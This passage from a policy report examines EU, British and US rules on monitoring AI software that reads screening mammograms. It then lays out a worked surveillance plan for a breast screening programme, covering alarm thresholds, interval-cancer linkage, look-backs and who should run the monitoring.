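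The Act may also not apply here. It gives systems already on the market before the start date a grace period until their design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply under the original text. The version that read her mammogram in January 2027 would fall into the grace period. Vara updated its product ten times during the German study, so whether the Act applies will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant.

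### Great Britain's wider definition

Great Britain's surveillance rules are in *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024). They apply to devices supplied from 16 June 2025, including those with European certification, according to *Introduction and scope* by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator. Manufacturers still use the EU form for incidents in Northern Ireland.

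The British definition of an incident includes one item that the European definition lacks: "an erroneous result provided by a diagnostic medical device", if the result informs a decision about medical treatment. A low score for an obvious cancer is an erroneous result, whatever sensitivity the manufacturer has advertised. The regulator, the MHRA, evidently thinks the definition can cover a decision not to recall someone, although that decision is arguably about further tests and not treatment. Its *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* lists false negatives as a cause of indirect harm, and its examples of incidents that may be reportable include an AI tool for identifying normal X-rays that misses an abnormality.

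A little doubt remains, because that example appears under a heading about software that fails to perform as its manufacturer specified. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* says, "If in doubt about whether to report an incident, report it." The deadlines are the same as in the EU. Before the new rules, manufacturers had 30 days to report an ordinary serious incident.

When devices from two manufacturers together cause an incident, the MHRA expects both manufacturers to report it. For example, if an X-ray upgrade lowered the AI's scores, both the X-ray company and the AI company would have to report. This rule is sensible for AI readers because each company might reasonably believe the other was at fault.

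British manufacturers also have a more demanding duty to monitor. Their surveillance plan must collect enough information for "an accurate characterisation of the performance of the device" and for a comparison with similar products. For an AI reader, an accurate characterisation has to include sensitivity, and the comparison requires the sensitivity of competing products. Manufacturers cannot calculate either from complaints and customer surveys.

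The regulations do not require the NHS or the cancer registry to help manufacturers find missed cancers, and no one has to send manufacturers registry data. In its guidance, the MHRA anticipates that a manufacturer may learn of an incident from a registry or a journal article, and asks it to name the source. The breast screening programme's procedure for obvious misses does not include telling an AI manufacturer.

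### American clinics and their negative mammograms

In the US, Part 803 of the federal device rules requires hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centres, including mammography centres, to report within ten working days any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. They report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices are exempt. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection.

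Although the US rules sound stricter than the European system, a clinic would have to suspect the software before reporting a missed cancer. In American screening, one radiologist typically makes the decision with the AI's marks on the screen, so when a cancer turns up later, the clinic will naturally conclude that the radiologist missed it. The federal rules also define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, including claims in the labelling, or otherwise to perform as intended. A manufacturer can therefore make the same argument about stated sensitivity as in Europe.

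Mammography clinics have a further set of federal rules, which the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, reproduces. Each clinic must run a medical outcomes audit at least once a year. It has to follow up every positive mammogram and calculate three figures:

- the share of women with positive mammograms who turn out to have cancer within a year
- the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened
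- the recall rate

A clinic can calculate all three required figures without knowing what happened to any woman with a normal result. The rules do not require it to calculate sensitivity or false negatives. It must review the earlier mammograms of a woman who develops cancer after a normal result, but only if her cancer becomes "known to the facility", so a clinic can comply without learning of any cancer it missed.

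One of the small clinics in Fenton's first study of CAD would normally miss about three cancers a year. If a faulty AI version caused it to miss six, its detection rate would fall from 4 to 3 per 1,000, well within the range of chance. The other two figures would probably change even less noticeably. The clinic must also break the results down by radiologist, but need not break them down by software version.

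The FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard 16*, approved in 2009, allows groups of clinics to combine their audits if they meet certain conditions. This produces more data, but the data are still about positive mammograms.

The US mammography rules do give regulators one strong power. If the FDA or a state agency believes that poor quality at a clinic may present a significant risk to health, it can call in the clinic's images for review. It can then order the clinic to notify patients, or notify them itself if the clinic is unable or unwilling. Regulators could in principle use this power after a faulty AI update, although the rule is aimed at individual clinics and the fault would affect every clinic using the update. In Europe and Britain, a manufacturer's safety notice goes to the users of the device, which for an AI reader means hospitals.

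US law has no general equivalent of the European surveillance plan. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a particular product after sale, normally for up to three years. In September 2025 it requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (*Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*). It asked which measures and data sources people rely on, how they detect drift, what prompts them to act, and how clinicians' use of the software affects the results. For screening, the question about data sources is the hardest. The request imposed no new duties.

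### Manufacturers monitor, programmes hold the outcomes

The table applies each set of rules to the woman's case, assuming that everyone accepts it as reportable.

| | EU | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the hospital report the miss? | Not under the device regulation; the AI Act requires it to tell the supplier, unless the grace period applies | No | Yes, to the manufacturer by 15 June 2029 |
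| Manufacturer's deadline | 26 June | 26 June | 11 July |
| Manufacturer's deadline if she had died | 21 June | 21 June | 11 July |
| Does device or AI law require anyone to look for cancers after normal results? | No | No | No |

The differences between the deadlines hardly matter, because by June 2029 the software had been in use for at least 29 months after her screen. The last row matters much more. In all three systems, the manufacturer has the broadest duty to monitor the software but cannot see which patients' cancers the software missed. The manufacturer knows which version it supplied to which hospital and receives whatever complaints people choose to send. The screening programme has the images and the readers' decisions, and the cancer registry has the diagnoses.

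Complaints are a poor substitute for a count of missed cancers. Suppose an AI reader handles 200,000 mammograms a year. At England's official rate of one false negative in 4,800 women, about 42 women would have an obvious cancer missed. If hospitals told the manufacturer about one case in eight, it would hear of about five. If it heard of ten the following year, the software might be missing twice as many cancers, or hospitals might be reporting twice the share of them. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator reading its trend report could tell which.

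The programme is no better placed to judge the product, because it sees only its own sites and may not know that a programme in another country has noticed the same kind of miss. A regulator could in theory combine the evidence from different programmes, but it depends on reports from manufacturers.

### Whether linkage should be compulsory

One remedy would be a law requiring any programme that uses an AI reader to link its AI records to a cancer registry and share the results. Current law does not go that far. Under the EU's device regulation, governments must "encourage" registers that allow independent evaluation of devices. The European Health Data Space, a separate EU regulation from 2025, is due to let researchers and companies apply for access to health records, including registry data, from March 2029. That should make linkage easier for manufacturers that want it, but will not require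 it of the others.

The best argument for making linkage compulsory is that voluntary linkage is slow. CervicalCheck and Ireland's cancer registry took most of a decade to start exchanging cases in both directions. The English research dataset took about four years, and more than half of that was spent waiting for permissions. A standing legal duty would remove much of the waiting. It would also give every product the same definition of a miss and a proper denominator, so regulators could compare them.

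Privacy is the most serious objection to linkage, which would combine a woman's screening history, cancer diagnosis and AI score, possibly against her wishes. If she has formally objected to the use of her records, the law would have to override her objection or accept a gap in the data. A few women might stop attending screening because of this. If 0.5% fewer women attended in England, screening would find about 100 fewer cancers a year.

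However, England and the Netherlands already do much of this linkage to count interval cancers. The new items would be the AI's version, threshold and score, which reveal little about a woman beyond her diagnosis. The manufacturer does not need her name, because the programme or the registry could do the matching and send it totals for each version, with unnamed images of the misses so that its engineers can look for the cause. The totals should cover many services, because a single service has so few obvious misses that someone who knew the hospital and the type of cancer could guess who the women were.

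Cost is a weaker objection in countries that already have a registry and an organised programme. If the extra work cost £2 million a year in England, that would be less than £1 for each woman screened. The law already makes surveillance the manufacturers' job, so they could reasonably pay for this work, provided they do not control the analysis. A flat fee would be hard on small companies, so a charge per mammogram would be fairer.

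Manufacturers would probably object to published comparisons, with some reason. A product that would be expected to miss nine visible cancers could easily miss 13 by chance, and hospitals might drop it for no good reason. A regulator could reduce this risk by waiting for several years of data before publishing and always giving the margin of error. The EU's device regulation protects trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest, but a count of missed cancers is hardly a trade secret.

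Hospitals worry instead, as Ireland's expert group did, that the records will lead to lawsuits. A linkage law would need to settle in advance whether patients can use the results in court, and any protection for hospitals should not stop a woman from learning about her own case.

For programmes that already have good registries, the case for compulsory reporting seems clearly stronger than the case against. The US is more difficult, because thousands of separate clinics do the screening, women move between them and each state runs its own cancer registry. The simplest change there would be to the mammography audit. Clinics could send their patient lists to the state registry once a year, receive records of the cancers that followed normal results, and report those cancers by software version. The FDA would have to collect the figures centrally, so small clinics would do the paperwork mainly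 for others' benefit.

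## A surveillance plan for one AI-read breast screening programme

Device law leaves most monitoring to manufacturers, who cannot see which cancers their software missed, so a screening programme must do much of the work of finding them itself. Suppose a programme screens 500,000 women a year, a little under a quarter of England's total, and invites each woman every three years. It has 20 services, each screening 25,000 women a year, and about 135 X-ray machines. One person reads each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI acts as the second reader and flags about 6.5% of women, and a panel settles disagreements between the two.

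Researchers largely agree on what such a programme should monitor. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, calls for regular checks of sensitivity, early detection and interval cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* adds the recall rate and the share of recalled women who are found to have cancer. It is harder to decide how far each figure has to move before anyone acts, which depends mostly on how many women the figure covers.

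### The record for each mammogram

Since October 2024, British hospitals have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, lists the contents: the company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which the hospital installed the product and that version. The year is not precise enough, because software can change several times within one, as Vara's did in Germany. The programme should therefore record the version used to read each mammogram.

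Here is what the record might look like for the woman who had a normal result in January 2027 and a cancer diagnosis in March 2029. The values are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Screen | 14 January 2027; service 8; X-ray machine 52, with its model and software version |
| AI reader | Product and version; threshold of 62, last changed on 3 November 2026 |
| AI output | Overall score of 31; score and position of every region, including those too low to mark |
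| First reader | Normal; entered on 16 January, before the AI result was visible |
| Extra reader | Not selected |
| Panel | Not needed |
| Added in 2029 | Date, side, position, size and grade of the cancer; the reviewers' verdict on the 2027 mammogram |

If the AI had flagged her and the panel had overruled it, the record should also give the panel's reason. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software that reads prostate biopsies, proposes recording why the pathologist accepted or rejected each AI suggestion. A short list of reasons to choose from would be better than free text, which nobody will have time to analyse for thousands of cases. The programme should also record when the AI cannot read a woman's mammograms. The English trial EDITH still counts such women in the group they were assigned to, according to its ISRCTN registration. The programme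 should keep them in its count too, because leaving them out would make the AI's results look better wherever it fails on difficult images.

At 10 kilobytes each, a year's records would take up 5 gigabytes, so there is no good reason to delete them.

### The timetable

| When | What the programme checks | What sets off an alarm | False alarms from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Share of mammograms with no AI score, by service | A rise of five percentage points | Almost none |
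| Weekly | Average AI score on each X-ray machine over the last four weeks | A move of four standard deviations, up or down | Fewer than one a year |
| Monthly | Cancers that the first reader found and the AI scored low, by service | A running total above 5 | Perhaps three a year |
| Quarterly | Cancers found, with their size, grade and type | 1,058 or fewer, when the programme expects 1,125 | One in about ten years |
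| Yearly | Cancers that only an extra human reader found, in a random tenth of mammograms | 27 or more, when the programme expects 17 | One in 50 years or more |
| Yearly, from 2029 | Interval cancers from the cancer registry | Two standard deviations above the expected number | One in about 44 years for each count |

A standard deviation measures how much a figure normally varies by chance. About two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average and 95% within two. For a count of rare events, such as cancers, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the count.

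### Weekly scores and monthly totals

Each machine screens about 71 women a week, and the AI would normally flag four or five of them, too few to tell a fault from chance variation. The average score is much more sensitive because every woman contributes to it. Assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an upgrade that lowered them enough to cut the flagged share from 6.5% to 3% would reduce each machine's four-week average by about six standard deviations, and the alarm would go off in about three weeks. The number of flags over four weeks would fall by only a little more than two standard deviations.

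The limit has to be wide because the programme makes about 7,000 of these checks a year. With a limit of two standard deviations, chance alone would trigger more than 300 alerts a year, and staff would soon stop looking at them. A limit of three would trigger about 19, and a limit of four fewer than one. Real scores will vary more than they would by chance alone, since Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week in London. The programme should therefore base each machine's limits on that machine's scores over the past year, with separate averages for women attending for the first time.

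The alarm also has to go off when the AI's rate of disagreement with the first reader falls, as well as when it rises. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of an AI tool for collapsed lungs whose disagreements with radiologists rise from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a review. In this programme, a rule that detected only rises would be unlikely to catch an AI reader that has started to miss cancers, because that reader will usually disagree with the first reader less often.

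Staff check monthly whether the AI still recognises cancers that a person has found. At one service the first reader finds about 16 cancers a month, and the AI would normally score one or two of them below the threshold. If that number doubled to about three, no single month would look odd, but a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become obvious. Each month, staff take the number of cancers the AI scored low, subtract 2 (a value between the normal and the doubled average), and add the result to a running total that cannot go below zero.

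| Month | Cancers the AI scored low | Minus 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

On average, this would detect a doubling in about six months. Each service would have a false alarm about every five to ten years, and the programme should test the limit on its own past data before relying on it. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested the same kind of chart on mammography software, with women grouped by age, race, breast density, type of scan and clinic, and found that the chart quickly detected declines in the groups where the software did worst.

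The monthly total can also help check a new AI version when some services switch before the rest. If two services switch three months early, their first readers will find about 94 cancers in that time, of which the AI should score about eight low. A version that scored 16 low would stand out before the other 18 services had switched to it. If all 20 services switched on the same day, none would still be using the old version for comparison.

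### What the quarterly figures can show

At NHS England's latest detection rate of 9.0 per 1,000 women, the programme would find 1,125 cancers a quarter, with a standard deviation of 34. If a loss of AI accuracy cut detection by 1 per 1,000, the quarterly figure would almost always reveal it. If clear misses doubled, detection would fall by only about 26 cancers, well within chance variation. A single service finds about 56 cancers a quarter, so its detection rate is nearly useless as an alarm.

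The detection rate can also stay the same while the software finds more non-invasive disease and fewer small invasive cancers, so the programme should count invasive cancers separately and track their size. Suppose half of the roughly 890 invasive cancers found each quarter are normally under 15 mm. Chance would seldom move that share by more than three or four percentage points, so a larger fall would suggest that the readers or the software were missing small tumours.

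Measuring sensitivity takes longer for smaller groups of women. If 1% of the women belong to an ethnic group, screening will find about 45 cancers in that group each year. Reaching the 150 cancers that Kelly and colleagues consider the minimum would take more than three years. They suggest rolling windows, which pool data from recent months and move forward as new data arrive.

### Keeping people on a tenth of the images

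All the checks so far depend on what the first reader found or on the scores. To find cancers that the first reader and the AI both missed, the programme needs another person to look at some of the images.

A pure comparison group would switch the AI off for some women and give them two human readers. This would show whether women do worse with AI than without it, which is the question most people care about, but the group would have to be very large to detect a difference in interval cancers. If a tenth of women were in it and the AI doubled the clear misses among the rest, interval cancer rates after one year of screening would differ by only 0.8 standard deviations. Even if half the women were in it, the difference would be 1.3. Switching the AI off also raises an ethical problem. If AI finds 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, as it did in Kelly and colleagues' simulation, screening 50,000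 women a year without it would miss about 80 cancers that screening with it could have found.

A better plan would leave the AI on for everyone and add a second human reader for a random tenth of women. The extra reader would not see the AI's result, and the first reader would not know which images had been selected. Every woman in the group would get at least the standard service. Of the 40 cancers that only the two human readers found in that simulation, 35 were invasive or high-grade. At the same rate, the extra readers would find about 17 such cancers a year among 50,000 women. If the number doubled to 34, the programme would have about a 90% chance of raising the alarm within the year.

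This group also serves as the random sample of cleared images described earlier. The programme can add the 5,000 cleared mammograms with the highest scores, spreading them through the year so that any cancer is found sooner.

The selection must be random. *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, Bunk and colleagues, 2022) reports nine months of live monitoring at six German units that used Vara's software. It compares 23,453 examinations read with AI and 37,019 read without it. After adjustment, the odds of finding cancer were 11% higher with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 6% lower to 31% higher. The examinations were not randomly allocated to the two groups. In the larger study by Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologists' habit of switching viewers nearly made a similar comparison unusable.

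Re-reading finds only cancers that a person can see, so a cancer that both the human readers and the AI miss will stay hidden until the woman develops symptoms or has her next screen.

### Counting the interval cancers

At a rate of 3 per 1,000, the 500,000 women screened in one year will have about 1,500 interval cancers over the next three years, with a standard deviation of about 39. If 7% of these are clear misses, an AI fault that doubled the clear misses would add 105 cancers, or 2.7 standard deviations. If the programme set its alarm at two standard deviations above the expected number, it would have about a 75% chance of noticing the fault.

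A single service would expect 75 interval cancers, and the same doubling would add about five. Its chance of noticing is about 9%.

The programme could get an earlier answer by counting only the cancers diagnosed soon after screening. The table uses Bennett and colleagues' rates for the first and second years after screening (0.55 and 1.13 per 1,000) and assumes the data come from the quicker, less accurate cancer dataset.

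| Women screened in 2027 | Answer available | Expected cancers | Standard deviation | Extra if clear misses double | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year only | Spring 2029 | 275 | 17 | 19 (1.2 SD) | 21% |
| First two years | Spring 2030 | 840 | 29 | 59 (2.0 SD) | 51% |
| All three years | Spring 2031 | 1,500 | 39 | 105 (2.7 SD) | 75% |
| All three years, one service | Spring 2031 | 75 | 9 | 5 (0.6 SD) | 9% |

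Waiting two years therefore raises the chance of noticing from about one in five to three in four. The first-year count may be more useful than it looks, because cancers that were already visible at screening should tend to cause symptoms sooner. If 15% of first-year interval cancers were clear misses instead of 7%, doubling the clear misses would add 41 cancers, or 2.5 standard deviations, and the programme could have a fairly good answer by spring 2029. The programme should not rely on that earlier date until reviewers have measured the share.

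These figures are optimistic, mainly because they assume that the programme knows exactly how many cancers to expect. If it has only the previous year's count to go on, which also varies by chance, the signal shrinks from 2.7 standard deviations to 1.9. The expected number can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Bennett and colleagues found that the national rate rose from 2.65 per 1,000 in 1997/98 to 3.18 in 2000/01. Among 500,000 women, that is 265 more cancers, two and a half times the effect of doubling the clear misses.

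The calculation also assumes that the fault lasts all year. A bad version that ran for only three months would add about 26 cancers, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The 7% is the weakest assumption. Subelack and colleagues judged that 31% of the Swiss interval cancers had been potentially missed, and at that share a doubling would add 465 cancers, which would be obvious. In Cambridge, reviewers put only one of about 225 in the lowest category, and at that share a doubling would add about seven.

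For the same reason, the programme should review the old mammograms as well as count the cancers. A rise in clear misses from 105 to 210 would be about ten standard deviations. The review has far more statistical power than the cancer rate, provided that reviewers in 2031 apply the same standard as reviewers did before AI was introduced. They probably won't if each service reviews its own cases, as normally happens under *Breast screening*. A central panel should instead review the cases from all 20 services, without knowing which women had the extra human reader.

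That panel could compare the rate of clear misses in the comparison group with the rate among the other 450,000 women. If the AI fault doubled the clear misses among the other women to about 190, the extra readers should keep the number in the comparison group to about ten, compared with 21 at the other women's rate. Chance would produce a gap that large about one year in 100. Some gap is normal because women in the comparison group have an additional reader, so the panel should look for a gap that widens.

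The panel should also look for clusters of misses on the same machine. The programme will learn of about two clear misses a week (105 a year), so an alarm for each would be pointless. Across 135 machines, that averages less than one per machine per year. Four or more on the same machine in a year would happen by chance only about once a year in the whole programme, which is rare enough to justify checking the machine.

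### After an alarm

Suppose that in May 2028 the average scores fall on five machines. The weekly check sets off an alarm after three weeks.

Staff check the data first because a clerical error often explains an alarm. They confirm that the number of mammograms matches the number of scores, that nobody has duplicated records or changed how the machines are labelled, and that the group does not include unusually many young women or first-time attenders. For an interval cancer alarm, they check whether the registry has changed how it matches records.

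They then run two tests on the AI. They run the stored copy of the current version on recent mammograms and compare its scores with the saved ones, and they run the installed software on a fixed set of old mammograms and compare its scores with those it gave before. If the installed software scores the old set differently, someone has changed the software or its settings, and the programme can go back to the previous version. If the scores match in both tests, the AI is unchanged and the images or the women are different. In this case the old set gets the same scores as before, and the image files show that all five machines had a software upgrade in the same week.

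The service can protect women before it finds the cause. A second person can start reading the mammograms from those five machines the same day, about 355 a week. The Royal College of Radiologists lists temporary suspension of the AI pending review among the possible responses, and a screening programme should decide beforehand who can order it. The English guidance, *Managing safety incidents in NHS screening programmes*, requires regional and national officials to be informed when someone recommends suspending screening. Switching off the AI arguably does not count as suspending screening, because women still have their mammograms, so the plan should explicitly require that the same officials be told when the AI is switched off.

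Switching off the AI everywhere would be much harder. The programme would need about 8,700 more human readings a week, and a few years after adoption it may no longer have the staff. It should therefore keep enough trained readers to cover those readings for at least a few weeks, even though this reduces the savings.

The programme then resets the threshold. About 1,400 mammograms taken since the upgrade are enough to set a provisional one at which the AI again flags 6.5%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. The programme can refine it as more images arrive, and use the monthly total to check whether the AI is again flagging the cancers that first readers find.

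Under the guidance, the service must notify the regional quality assurance service and the local screening and immunisation team as soon as it suspects an incident. If the incident could be serious, the service should report it as serious at first and downgrade it later if necessary. The national programme manages incidents in software it has commissioned. If each hospital buys its own AI, 20 hospitals could each be handling part of the same fault, which is a good argument for a national contract. NHS England is rewriting the guidance to fit a new framework for safety incidents, and the new version could cover AI.

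### Deciding on a look-back

The official *Screening incident glossary* defines a look-back as a review of screening records to identify people whom an incident has harmed or put at risk. A look-back is fairly easy in the May 2028 example. About 1,400 women had mammograms on the five machines during the four weeks before the service responded. Because the programme kept every score, it can apply the corrected threshold to find the roughly 50 women whom the AI should have flagged. Radiologists would re-read only those women's images and might find one cancer. Without the weekly check, the fault could have continued for three years and affected about 55,000 women, about 44 of whom would have had a cancer that the AI should have caught.

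A blind spot is much harder to deal with. Suppose the comparison group shows that a new version gives low scores to one kind of tumour, and all 20 services used that version for three months. No threshold will separate the affected women from the other 125,000. Re-reading all the images at 30 seconds each would take about 1,000 hours, which is manageable, but the recalls would be a larger burden. If readers called back 4%, 5,000 women would have further tests, and perhaps 50 of them would have a cancer that was clearly missed, through either the fault or ordinary error. In normal screening, 5,000 recalls would find more than 1,000 cancers.

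It would probably still be right to look, but only with a narrower search. The panel could describe the kind of tumour that the version misses, and a newer version or another company's product could pick out mammograms with similar features. If two years had passed, it would be better to invite the women early for a new mammogram than to re-read the old one, because a tumour that was faint in 2027 should be easier to see by 2029.

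Data from the comparison group and the AI's scores can justify a look-back within months, while the women can still benefit, so the programme should not have to wait for interval cancers to confirm a fault.

### Telling women

When the service recalls a woman after a look-back, it should tell her that the reason is a fault in the original reading. It should also contact women in the affected group who have since been diagnosed with cancer. If the correct threshold would have flagged a woman's mammogram, the programme should treat the duty of candour as applying, whatever category the reviewers gave the mammogram.

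Whether to tell the other women in the affected group depends on how far the look-back can reassure them. After a threshold error, the 1,350 whose scores stayed below the corrected threshold had the reading they were meant to have. A letter might worry them for no benefit, though a public notice would be reasonable. After a blind spot, the programme cannot say that any of the women had the reading they were meant to have, so it should tell all 125,000 and give them advice on symptoms and a working telephone number. Given what happened in Ireland, the plan should also name the people who will tell them.

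### Who should run it

The vendor understands its software best and will usually be the one to correct it, so it needs the records of the misses. But the vendor should not set the alarm limits or decide whether an alarm is real. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) proposes a single national monitoring system for AI medical devices, partly because some health professionals worry about vendors "marking their own homework". Kelly and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, also call for independent platforms that monitor performance in real time.

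The programme's managers also have an interest in favourable results, because they will have chosen the product and may have cut reading staff because of it. The regional quality assurance service, or a university under contract, would be better placed to do the analysis, with its own copy of the records and a duty to publish results for each AI version every year.

The nearest existing system is Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology (2024) launched in the United States in November 2024. It collects AI results, patient characteristics and details of each scan. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, it also monitors equipment and software versions, and compares each site with national benchmarks and similar facilities. The registry would be very useful for spotting drift, but its main measure, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*,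 is agreement between the AI's output and the radiologist's report. A cancer that both miss therefore counts in the AI's favour.

It is also at an early stage. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining. Even the Mayo Clinic's team, which builds its own software, has only recently increased its focus on monitoring the 17 imaging algorithms it has put into use since 2019, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) in *State of the AI*.

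### Cost

The extra readings would take roughly 420 hours a year at the 30 seconds that German radiologists spent on an unlabelled mammogram, and the 5,000 high-scoring ones would take another 40. Together they would use about 11% of the reading time that the AI saves. The review of interval cancers would take longer, perhaps 500 hours if two reviewers each spend ten minutes per case, but the NHS already requires it. With four analysts, registry fees and a small budget for tests on the X-ray machines, my guess is that the whole plan might cost about £500,000 a year, or £1 for each woman screened. That leaves out the reserve of trained readers, which could easily cost more than everything else.

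The clinics should not have to do this work. In the Royal College's 2024 census, 37% of radiology departments said AI had increased their workload and 56% said it had made no difference. If each of the 20 services ran its own charts and investigated its own alarms, some would do it badly, and none would have enough cancers to learn much from the results.
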